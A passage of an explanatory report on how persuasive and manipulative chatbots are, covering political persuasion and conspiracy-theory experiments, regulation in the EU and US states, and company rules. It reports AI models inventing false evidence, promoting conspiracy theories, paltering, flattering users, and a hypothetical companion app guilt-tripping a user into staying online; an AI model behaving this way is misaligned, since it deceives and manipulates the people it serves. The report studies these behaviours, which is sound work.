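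The false claims don't seem to be what made the models persuasive. Versions that made more false claims were no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The researchers also told one large Llama model to make up information, and it became no more persuasive. That was a weak test, though, because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. The most likely explanation for the false claims is that a model that has to keep producing evidence runs short of good evidence and makes false claims instead.

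### Why personal data helped so little

Personalization made chatbots only slightly more persuasive in tests by Hackenburg and colleagues, although many people have feared since the Cambridge Analytica scandal that political persuaders who know a lot about each voter will be hard to resist. The researchers tried three methods. They gave chatbots the user's starting opinion and reasons, trained models on conversations that included details such as age and party, and gave the same details to the model that picked the replies. The chatbots moved people 8.5 points without personalization. Personalization added 0.43 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point.

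A smaller experiment by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, seems to contradict this. In it, 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4. When the researchers gave GPT-4 facts such as its opponent's age, education and political affiliation, the odds that the opponent agreed more with it afterwards were 81% higher than in a debate with a human. Without those facts, GPT-4 had no significant advantage over humans.

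The two results differ less than they appear to. An 81% increase in odds raises a 50% chance to about 64%, and the interval around the estimate was wide, from 26% to 161%. The 81% figure also compares a chatbot that had personal data with a human, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues compared the same chatbots with and without the data. In Salvi's experiment, the chatbot with the data had a statistically significant advantage over humans and the chatbot without it did not, which is weak evidence of a difference between the two chatbots.

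The form of the conversation may matter too. Salvi's participants argued for an assigned side in a short, structured debate, so their opponent couldn't learn much about their own views. In an ordinary chat, someone who worries about the cost of a policy will soon mention it. A chatbot that starts with no information about the user may catch up within a few messages with one that was given some. Neither team tested this explanation.

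### Candidates in three elections

People may hold firmer views about candidates than about policies they have rarely considered. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, December 2025) describes experiments held before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, in which people talked with a chatbot randomly assigned to support one of the two leading candidates.

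The American experiment had more than 2,000 participants and took place during the 2024 contest between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris after about six minutes. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points toward Trump. Cornell University reported that in Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

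Americans had been hearing about Trump for nine years by then, so the chatbots probably had less new information to give them. This explanation fits the other evidence on facts, as does the team's finding that the chatbots persuaded people mostly with relevant evidence rather than psychological techniques. But in all three countries, the chatbots that supported the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims.

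Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, notes in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) that these conversations changed candidate preferences more than traditional video ads do, though he also argues against alarm. A shift on a preference scale doesn't necessarily change a vote. A Trump supporter who moves from 10 to 14 will almost certainly still vote for Trump.

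### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

If facts persuade people, a true claim should be easier to argue for than a false one, because more good evidence supports it. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with a total of 3,996 Americans. Each person described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. In fact-checking, 91% of the theories were rated false. A chatbot then argued either for or against the theory.

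| Chatbot | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 points | −12.9 points |
| GPT-4o, told to argue only with accurate claims | +4.6 points | −11.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 points | −17.1 points |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 points | −18.5 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 points | −25.3 points |

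The first two rows show no advantage for the truth on average. GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards made hardly any difference, because the standard model argued for the theory in 97% of the conversations in which it was supposed to. One participant's confidence that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behavior rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o supported the idea with invented evidence.

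In the first two experiments, people also rated the misleading chatbot, which promoted the theory, as more informative and more collaborative than the one that argued against it. The researchers suggest that people rated it higher because it supported an idea they already found partly believable, while the other chatbot challenged that idea. A chatbot that seems agreeable may therefore only be repeating what its user already partly believes.

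Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments cut the effect of promoting a conspiracy theory by roughly two-thirds. Part of the reduction came from the approximately 15% of conversations in which GPT-4o failed to argue for the theory, often arguing against it once it started listing facts. Even when it did promote the theory, it was less convincing than without the instruction. The instruction did not significantly weaken its arguments against conspiracy theories.

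It didn't remove the danger completely. The share of clearly false claims in favor of a theory fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, but belief still rose because the chatbot could arrange true facts to suggest a false conclusion. Costello and colleagues call this "paltering", and many people would consider it manipulative even when every sentence is true. Paltering is harder to police than lying because a fact-checker would find little to correct.

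In the fourth experiment, the researchers used newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude, Gemini and Grok mostly went along with this, and between 41% and 89% of their claims in favor of the theories were false. GPT-5.2 rarely did. When told to promote a theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused to take part in another 15.6%, and belief in the theories fell by 14 points. A developer can evidently build a capable model that resists such instructions, but three of the four companies hadn't done so.

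More encouragingly, another chatbot conversation after the experiment corrected the false claims, and people who had talked with the first version of GPT-4o ended up believing the theory 5.8 points less than they had at the start. The participant who had been 99% sure about the aircraft dropped to 10%. Outside an experiment, there may be nobody to correct the chatbot's claims so soon.

People were also much more careful about what they would say in public, and being half convinced of a theory in private did not necessarily make them willing to post in support of it. After a chatbot argued against a theory, the share who would post a message supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. After Claude or Grok promoted one, that share rose by less than 9 points, which was not statistically significant.

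### Chatbots against debaters and fundraisers

A 10-point shift in opinion doesn't show that a chatbot is more persuasive than a good human campaigner. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with humans directly, in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Participants discussed one of ten British policies by text with either an AI model or a human, and the researchers didn't tell them which.

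The humans had good reason to try hard, because the best in most groups could win up to £1,000. The 56 elite debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and were paid for about eight hours of research.

| Persuader | Effect on opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| 132 ordinary survey participants | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
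| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

AI beat the elite debaters by 4.6 points. Of those who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the human groups. No individual human did better than AI did on average.

The team then let 43 of the debaters study the AI that had beaten them. For about eight hours, they could chat with it, review their old conversations and see what it would have written at any point. Afterward they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their results improved too little to rule out chance. AI still beat them by 4.1 points in this second experiment.

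The coached debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once. When the team limited the AI to about 50 words per message and made it wait as long as a human, its advantage over the debaters fell to zero (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6 points), and the number of factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

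This is strong evidence that the AI's advantage depended on how much it could write. The number of claims explains much of that advantage, but not all of it. Coaching the debaters added about 1.6 claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies that they went from around 3 claims to between 4 and 5. They were therefore as persuasive as the slowed-down AI with fewer than half as many claims. Skilled people seem to persuade more with each claim, or to do something else persuasive that the count doesn't measure.

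Participants were very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as closely associated with feeling well informed as accurate ones.

In the final experiment, canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6 tried to raise money for Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had already raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it. Compared with a chat about something else, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude increased it by 21.3 pence, over three times as much.

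That result doesn't show that Claude would be a better fundraiser on a doorstep. Canvassers learn largely by talking to people, but here they had to type, and they couldn't paste in prepared text or start writing while they waited for a reply. Claude also had instructions to explain what individual donations achieve, a strategy that had done well in an earlier experiment. But the result is directly relevant to text messaging, which charities and campaigns use a great deal to persuade people.

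### From opinions to petitions

The earlier experiment tested whether chatbots can get people to take political action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask 14,779 British adults to sign one of eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, child poverty and democratic reform. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive messages from the organization running the petition.

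Conversations lasted seven minutes on average. In the first of two studies, the share of people who signed was 12.8 percentage points higher than in a control group that had chatted about something unrelated. In the second study, which gave the chatbots different instructions, it was 19.7 points higher. Unlike shifts on an opinion scale, these are differences in the share of people who signed, so they amount to about one extra signature for every eight conversations in the first study and every five in the second.

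Facts turned out to be less useful here. In the second study, the researchers compared eight strategies:

- Information about the issue raised signing by 16.2 points, the least of the eight, although it was among the best at changing opinions.
- Helping people plan exactly when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points.
- Starting with a small request and building up raised it by 20.6 points.
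- A combination of all the techniques raised it by 23.7 points.

The other four, which included emotional appeals, fell between 16.2 and 20.6 points. No technique was far ahead of the rest, and even the weakest had a large effect. Any friendly, well-informed request from a chatbot may get many people to sign, whichever technique the chatbot uses.

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that effects on opinion and effects on action are unrelated, because the versions that changed the most minds didn't collect the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects in the first study was 0.05, but with only 15 versions to compare, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.55, so a moderate link is still possible. The team's analysis of who responded is more informative. It found that opinions moved mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing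 rose mostly among those who already had.

A campaign could therefore use a chatbot to get its supporters to act without changing anyone's opinion. Experiments that measure only opinions would miss this effect. But signing a petition is a small commitment, and nobody has shown that the same techniques would get people to vote, let alone change their vote.

### Whether warmth adds anything

None of these experiments compared a warm chatbot with a neutral one that made the same political argument. The evidence about how much personality adds is only indirect, and most of it suggests that personality affects opinions much less than information does.

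Listening is the closest thing to warmth that the teams tested. In the *Science* study, chatbots instructed to draw out the user's views before arguing were less persuasive than those given no particular strategy. But a chatbot that spends half the conversation listening has less time to present facts, so this result doesn't separate the effect of listening from the effect of presenting fewer facts. An experiment by Erik Santoro and others, cited by Hackenburg and colleagues, comes closer to doing so. It found that adding attentive, nonjudgmental listening to video conversations between people made the conversations no more persuasive.

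In the contest with experts, the human persuaders reported relying mainly on stories, the other person's values or open questions in 71% of their conversations. These conversations were no more persuasive than those that relied on facts. But the persuaders chose their own approach, and some may have turned to stories when facts weren't working.

Slowing the AI down also lowered ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much people had learned, each by about 12 points. People felt less understood (by 6.8 points) and enjoyed the conversation less (by 6.4). The researchers take this as a sign that information mattered most. That is probably right, but the experiment changed both the information people received and how they felt about the conversation. Someone who gets a full, quick answer may feel understood partly for that reason.

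In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), Wise, Zhou and colleagues had 336 Americans discuss defense spending with a neutral chatbot or with one that argued for more or less of it. They kept the facts the same and changed the values that the chatbot appealed to. On average, the chatbots that took a side moved people's preferences in the intended direction. However, over half of the liberals who talked with the chatbot that favored more spending became more attached to their original view, as did a third of the conservatives who talked with the one that favored less.

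These results suggest that presentation can matter even when the facts don't change, and that the wrong presentation can backfire. The study was small and exploratory and covered one issue, and more than a third of those who signed up didn't finish or had technical problems. If people who disliked their chatbot were more likely to leave, the results would make the chatbots look more persuasive than they were.

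The evidence from outside politics is similar. Tone made little difference in Cheng and colleagues' experiment on personal disputes, and personality made little difference in the experiment with the invented wildlife charity.

A chatbot's personality might still affect how persuasive it is by changing how much people trust it. In Costello and colleagues' research on conspiracy theories, people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, in either direction, while frequent users of AI changed theirs less. If a friendly manner made people trust chatbots in general, it could make them easier to persuade. But people who trust AI differ from others in many ways, so trust may not explain the larger changes, and experiments on warmth and trust have had mixed results.

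### From paid experiments to real elections

Participants in these experiments were paid to read what a chatbot wrote about politics, but most voters would never read such text for a campaign. Simon argues that getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them. Even if a party builds a chatbot as good as the one that beat the debaters, it may find that hardly anyone wants to spend 14 minutes discussing tax policy with it.

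An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a campaign's chatbot moves everyone it talks to by 10 points, one voter in 50 agrees to talk, and 15% of the effect lasts until election day:

10 × 1/50 × 0.15 = 0.03 points

That is the average effect across the whole electorate. It would rise to 0.06 points if the chatbot were twice as persuasive, and to 0.75 points if half of all voters talked to the original chatbot.

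The assumption that 15% of the effect lasts is realistic. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants in the expert contest five to ten months later. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared. The AI kept about 15% of its effect, at least as large a share as the humans kept.

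In a real campaign, the other side would respond. If both parties have equally good chatbots, their effects may largely cancel out, as the effects of political advertising often do. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, a second, corrective conversation quickly undid the effect of the first.

Zhongren Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter with a language model would cost between $48 and $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. But they also concluded that traditional campaigning is currently much easier to expand. A campaign can quickly buy more television advertising, while its chatbot can only reach people who want to talk to it.

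All of this applies to a campaign that has to find its own audience. The companies behind popular chatbots already have one. The AP-NORC poll before the midterms showed that some voters turn to AI for help with their ballots. These voters start the conversation themselves, when they want an answer. They may also ask again the following week, which could renew a fading effect, although nobody has yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

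Hackenburg and colleagues note that campaigns and covert influence operations are reportedly already using AI for two-way text conversations with voters. They also warn that the companies supplying the models could give one side an advantage by deciding which positions their chatbots will argue for, even if every party had equal access to the technology.

The laboratory results don't translate directly to such everyday use either. In nearly all these experiments, the researchers told the chatbot to argue for one side, whereas someone who asks ChatGPT about a ballot measure normally gets an attempt at a balanced summary. A small, unintended slant would presumably have a smaller effect than deliberate persuasion, though users would be unlikely to notice it.

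A chatbot's personality may matter more here than in any single argument. If attention is the main limit on political persuasion, a chatbot that people enjoy talking to has an advantage before it mentions politics. Friendliness and flattery made chatbots more appealing in the experiments by Kirk and Cheng, although much of the appeal of friendliness wore off within a month. A voter who is used to asking a likable chatbot about recipes and work emails may well ask it about the election too.

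## Laws and company rules on manipulative chatbots

Laws and company rules place some limits on how companies can exploit a chatbot's appeal. The European Union bans manipulative AI, but only where serious harm is likely. Several American states require companion chatbots to identify themselves as AI and to respond to suicidal users. OpenAI and Anthropic have written stricter rules for their own models. Outsiders can test whether the models follow these rules but have little power to enforce them.

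### The EU's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act lists the uses of AI that are illegal. These bans have been enforceable since February 2, 2025, according to the law firm CMS. Point (a) bans manipulation when four conditions all hold:

- A company or other organization sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
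- The techniques aim to distort people's behavior materially, or have that effect. They must noticeably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
- The decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* explain each condition. They are not binding, as DLA Piper (2025) noted of the draft, so a court could interpret the law differently.

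A subliminal technique is one people can't consciously notice, such as an image flashed too quickly to see. A manipulative technique undermines free choice, typically by exploiting a bias or psychological weakness, and a deceptive one presents false or misleading information. A technique can fall into these categories even if the company didn't intend it to. The Commission notes that a system can learn to manipulate from its training data or from human feedback. GPT-4o became too flattering in a similar way in April 2025.

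Manipulation that is "merely incidental" is exempt if the company took suitable precautions. Invented facts might not count as deception if the company has warned users and built in safeguards, and the chatbot isn't meant for or used in sensitive areas such as health, education or elections.

Material distortion means a substantial effect on behavior. As in EU consumer law, authorities normally ask how an average member of the affected group would react, and they don't have to prove that anyone changed a decision. If the manipulation is highly personalized, they can consider one individual instead.

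The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Authorities consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. The requirement of significant harm excludes many systems. The Commission considers it unlikely that even a therapy chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking would cause such harm. The requirement would also be hard to apply to a chatbot that changed votes with false claims, because a changed vote isn't an injury or a financial loss, and the guidelines treat harm to society mainly as something that can add to harm to individuals.

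Point (b) separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, such as extreme poverty. Authorities still have to show material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but not that the person's ability to make an informed decision was impaired. Loneliness is not on the list because anyone can be lonely, although exploiting it can still fall under point (a).

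Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission says authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because the penalties are severe.

### A companion app that begs its users to stay

Suppose a woman named Elena talks to a companion chatbot called Nova most evenings. Whenever she says goodnight, Nova replies that it will be alone in the dark until she comes back. She usually stays for another half hour. After six months she is sleeping badly and has stopped seeing her friends.

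Nova's technique probably meets the second condition. Its claim that it will suffer in the dark is misleading, because chatbots have no known capacity to suffer, and its plea exploits Elena's guilt. If another user created the character, the company might call the plea incidental. But De Freitas and colleagues found manipulative goodbyes in five of the six companion apps they tested, so a company could hardly say it had no reason to expect them.

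Distortion is harder to prove. In De Freitas's experiment, such messages kept people for less than two minutes on average, which looks minor, but Elena stays much longer almost every night. She knows that Nova is begging her to stay, but the ban also covers influence that people notice and can't resist. An authority would have to show that the pleas keep her there, rather than her enjoyment of the conversation. The best evidence would be an internal company test comparing pleas with a polite goodbye.

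Harm is the most uncertain part of the case. The European Commission gives an example of a companion app that the ban covers and one that it doesn't. The first makes users emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behavior, with possible consequences as serious as suicide. The second uses a human-like design to hold users' attention but isn't likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence. Nova is somewhere in between. The company could cite Kirk and colleagues' trial, in which a month with a friendly chatbot had no average effect on wellbeing, although that chatbot wasn't designed to beg. The company could also argue that Elena's troubles had other causes.

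On the current evidence, an authority would probably struggle to prove a breach in cases involving adults like Elena. It would have a much better case if she were 14. The guidelines describe a human-like system that fosters unhealthy attachment in children and manipulates how long they spend on it, and they call for extra caution when the risk to children is uncertain. For adults, EU consumer law may be more useful, because it bans misleading and aggressive business practices without requiring proof of significant harm.

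### What the AI Act requires of chatbots and tutors

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission (2026) interprets the exception as covering only cases where the average user would have almost no doubt. A notice in the terms and conditions isn't enough, and neither is a vague label such as "assistant".

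One clear notice before the first conversation that the chatbot is an AI will usually be enough. Companion apps and chatbots that talk with children or people in distress will probably need to repeat it periodically. A chatbot must also disclose that it is an AI when someone asks. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

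The AI Act also bans systems that infer students' emotions in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or typing rhythm. A school's chatbot tutor may therefore infer that a pupil is bored from the words she types, but not from her voice. Most chatbot tutors work mainly in text, so the ban does not stop them from detecting a pupil's frustration and responding to it. A school may not require pupils to use a language app that infers emotions from biometric data, though they may use one at home.

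Other educational uses are legal but "high-risk", which brings duties such as risk management, data checks and human oversight. Limante (2026), in *AI in Education*, lists four: deciding who gets into a school or course, evaluating what students have learned, assessing what level of education they should receive, and detecting cheating in tests. The European Commission explains that such systems can determine the course of someone's education and career.

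A chatbot tutor that grades pupils and uses the results to choose their next lesson would probably qualify as high-risk, but one that only answers homework questions probably wouldn't. A sycophantic homework helper could therefore avoid the duties for high-risk systems, although it might leave just as many mistakes uncorrected.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 with a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that the law postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The official text on EUR-Lex also adds bans on AI for making child sexual abuse material and non-consensual sexual images, but leaves the rules on manipulation unchanged.

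| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people | February 2, 2025 |
| Ban on inferring emotions in education | February 2, 2025 |
| Duty to disclose that a chatbot is an AI | August 2, 2026 |
| High-risk duties in education | December 2, 2027 (originally August 2, 2026) |

### American state laws

American states have regulated a type of product, the companion chatbot, or a type of service, therapy, and have mostly avoided defining manipulation. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) compares the laws of California, Washington and Oregon in detail. Washington and Oregon enacted the first two state chatbot laws of 2026.

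| Law | Who is covered | Main requirements | Enforcement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's AI companion law | Operators of AI companions | Notice that the chatbot isn't human, at the start and every three hours; protocol for suicidal users | Attorney general; up to $15,000 a day | In force since November 2025 |
| Illinois's AI therapy law | Anyone offering therapy in the state | No therapy by AI; licensed therapists may use it for administrative and supporting tasks | State regulator; up to $10,000 per violation | In force since August 2025 |
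| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Notice if users could be misled; break reminders every three hours for known minors; suicide protocol | Lawsuits by injured users | In force since January 2026 |
| Washington HB 2225 | Operators of companion chatbots | Notice at the start and every three hours, or every hour for minors; no claiming to be human; protocol that includes eating disorders | Consumer Protection Act, including private lawsuits | In force from January 2027 |
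| Oregon SB 1546 | Operators of AI companions | Notice if users could be misled; break reminders for likely minors; suicide protocol with further help for users who remain at risk | Private lawsuits | In force from January 2027 |

The laws also differ in how much an operator must know about a user's age. California's extra protections apply when the operator knows that a user is a minor. Oregon's apply even if the operator only has reason to believe so, as it might if a user keeps mentioning eighth-grade homework. Washington's apply to known minors and to chatbots directed at minors.

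Oregon's law comes closest to regulating a chatbot's personality. It requires operators to prevent chatbots from simulating romantic interest or emotional dependence with minors, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*. If the chatbot Nova told a 14-year-old that it would be alone in the dark without her, its operator would probably be breaking this rule. Oregon wouldn't have to prove that she had been seriously harmed, whereas an authority enforcing the EU's ban would.

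Beginning in July 2027, California will require operators to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, and Oregon has a similar rule. The counts will be hard to interpret, because a chatbot could have a high count if it attracts many people in distress, recognizes distress well, or sends a hotline number even to users who mention minor troubles.

### Federal action

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Character Technologies, to explain how they test for harm to children and teenagers, approve characters and make money from engagement. Such an inquiry lets the FTC obtain internal data that outside researchers never see, but it isn't an accusation of breaking the law. The FTC can also sue chatbot companies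 for unfair or deceptive practices under its existing powers.

In October 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to check users' ages. That December, President Trump issued an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also called for a national framework that would override state laws, except those on child safety. Protections for minors may therefore be more secure than rules that cover adults, such as Illinois's limits on AI therapy.

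### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. It bars them from steering users toward an agenda of their own, whether by psychological manipulation or by leaving out relevant facts. Under the Spec, models also should not flatter users or change their stated position just to please someone. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section on respecting users' ties to other people, which discourages replies that could encourage isolation or emotional reliance on ChatGPT.

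OpenAI wants its models to be objective about politics by default. It allows them to write persuasive political text for a general audience, but not text that exploits the characteristics of a particular person or group. Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that this rule targets one of the weaker techniques, since personalization added much less to a chatbot's persuasiveness than facts did.

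Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. The company wants Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments and emotional appeals that are accurate and relevant. It suggests that something has probably gone wrong if Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling users how it is influencing them. Nova would fail this test because it couldn't easily tell Elena that it was making her feel guilty to keep her online.

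The constitution also warns against flattering users or encouraging reliance that isn't in their real interest. Claude can support someone who depends on it emotionally while showing that it cares about the person having other support too. On divisive political questions, Claude should be fair to all sides and generally not share its own opinions. Businesses that build products on Claude can give it another name and personality, but may not make it work against their own users.

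### Whether models follow the rules

In October 2025, OpenAI tested an updated GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about emotional reliance. An automated grader found that 97% of its replies met the company's standard, compared with 50% for the previous version. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI wrote both the standard and the test.

Anthropic tested political even-handedness in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). It gave models 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair covering one topic from opposing political viewpoints, and compared the quality of the replies. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94% and GPT-5 89%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies, including its own, which is an obvious weakness, although Anthropic published the method so that others could repeat the test. A model could also score well by helping both sides equally well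 with misleading arguments.

Independent tests gave less favorable results. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 was willing to promote conspiracy theories, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's rules on honesty. In tests by Moore and Pulipaka, Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes showed relationship-related behavior and GPT-6 Astra sometimes flattered users. The cases in those tests were deliberately difficult, but manipulative operators and distressed users also produce difficult cases.

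Most of these tests measure what a chatbot writes rather than how it affects people. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Google DeepMind separately measured how often the model used manipulative techniques and whether participants changed their beliefs or behavior. The experiments covered public policy, finance and health, and included more than 10,000 people in the United States, Britain and India.

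The model manipulated participants when told to, and it could change what they believed and did. But using manipulative techniques more often didn't reliably make it more successful, and the results varied between subjects and countries. A company therefore can't show that its chatbot is safe by counting manipulative sentences, or by testing it only on American investors. The September 2025 version of DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had already added harmful manipulation to the dangers the company monitors in its most advanced models. The threshold concerns manipulation that could cause severe harm on a large scale, so an app could spoil the evenings of many users, as happened to Elena, without reaching it.

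### What an AI label achieves

Disclosure is the most common requirement in these laws, but it does little to reduce persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments on policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some people that an expert AI wrote the message, told others that a human expert wrote it, and gave the rest no author. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference.

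Cheng and colleagues found the same with flattering personal advice. This makes sense if people respond mainly to content, because a good argument about college sports is just as good whether a person or a machine makes it, and praise is pleasant from either.

Medical advice may be an exception. Reis and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2024 that people rated the same advice as less reliable and less empathetic when they believed AI had been involved, and were slightly less willing to follow it. This reaction could protect people from bad advice but would also put them off good advice. The participants judged written examples, so they might act differently if they were ill themselves.

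Labeling a chatbot as an AI can still stop it from passing as a human, which is useful even if the chatbot changes opinions just as much. But users of companion apps usually know they are talking to a machine. Elena's problem is that Nova says it suffers when she leaves, and "I am an AI" doesn't contradict that. The Future of Privacy Forum recommends also telling users that the chatbot can't feel emotions, which addresses the claim more directly.

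Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argue in *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* (2026) that such reminders could distress isolated people, some of whom confide in a chatbot because it isn't human. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and it deserves testing in a trial before more states require hourly reminders.

A reminder every three hours will seldom appear, so most users will see only the notice at the start. In Fang and colleagues' trial, even the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour a day with ChatGPT. The few people who do talk for three hours without a break may be the ones who most need an interruption, since several tests have found that safeguards weaken in long conversations.

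### Objections to regulating chatbots

In the United States, the main legal objection to these laws is free speech. The judge in the Garcia case wasn't persuaded by it at an early stage, but higher courts may disagree. Laws requiring notices are fairly safe from this objection, because American courts generally let governments require businesses to state plain, uncontroversial facts about their products.

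Rules about what a chatbot may say are more vulnerable to First Amendment challenges. To enforce Oregon's ban on simulated emotional dependence, a court has to judge the content of a conversation. The state can argue that begging a child not to log off is a sales tactic, not an opinion. But the goal of protecting children won't be enough by itself to justify the ban. In 2011, the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors.

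Another objection is that the laws don't clearly define what they regulate. Washington's law covers chatbots that give human-like responses and can sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. IAPP's *A view from DC* warns that a company could fall under the law just by using a chatbot to build brand loyalty. California's definition could also include tutors and general assistants, according to Gluck.

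Oregon defines a companion more narrowly, as a chatbot that remembers past conversations, asks unprompted questions about emotional topics and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. This makes it clearer to businesses whether the law covers them, but a company could avoid the law by removing only the unprompted questions. A good reason for a broader definition is that many people confide in general products such as ChatGPT, which a law limited to apps that advertise friendship would not cover.

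Restrictions can also take away support that people value. Illinois has the strictest rule, and at least one AI therapy app, Ash, responded by blocking new users there. General chatbots remain available in the state as long as nobody offers them as therapy. Residents who can't afford a therapist may therefore use a general chatbot instead of an app designed for mental health.

Therabot's good results came from a trial in which staff supervised the chatbot, and few commercial apps offer such supervision. Supporters of Illinois's ban can cite this, but it is an argument for requiring supervision and evidence of benefit. The ban would apply even to an app that had both, unless a licensed therapist provided the therapy.

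## Weighing chatbot influence against the user's autonomy

Autonomy is people's capacity to form beliefs and make choices by their own reasoning and values. A chatbot can weaken it by influencing people in the wrong way, which philosophers usually call manipulation, though they disagree about how to define it. A law can also override autonomy by deciding for adults which chatbots they may talk to. Illinois, for example, protects people from bad AI therapy by removing an option that some of them would choose.

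### Three accounts of manipulation

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by exploiting weak points in how that person decides. Their *Online Manipulation* (2019) opens with a report that Facebook let advertisers target teenagers when they felt "worthless" and "insecure". A teenager who saw such an ad could not easily have known why it appeared at that moment.

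The idea that manipulation is hidden influence fits a writing assistant that slants its suggestions without the writer noticing. It doesn't cover the companion chatbot Nova, which pleads with its user Elena even though she can see exactly what it is doing. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Robert Noggle's survey for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that people usually notice nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips but still call them manipulative.

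On another account, manipulation is influence that bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would be the clearest example if it worked as well as people imagine. Chatbots do very little of this, because users read their replies and think about them. If "bypassing reason" instead means any influence other than argument, the account is too broad, because it would include graphic warnings about smoking and even dressing up for a job interview.

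A more promising version is that manipulation corrupts people's reasoning by tricking them into a false belief or an inappropriate emotion. Shakespeare's Iago does this to Othello, and a chatbot does it when it invents a statistic. But a teenager who nags for a new phone may not trick anyone. The parents know what the teenager wants and may give in because they are tired of hearing about it.

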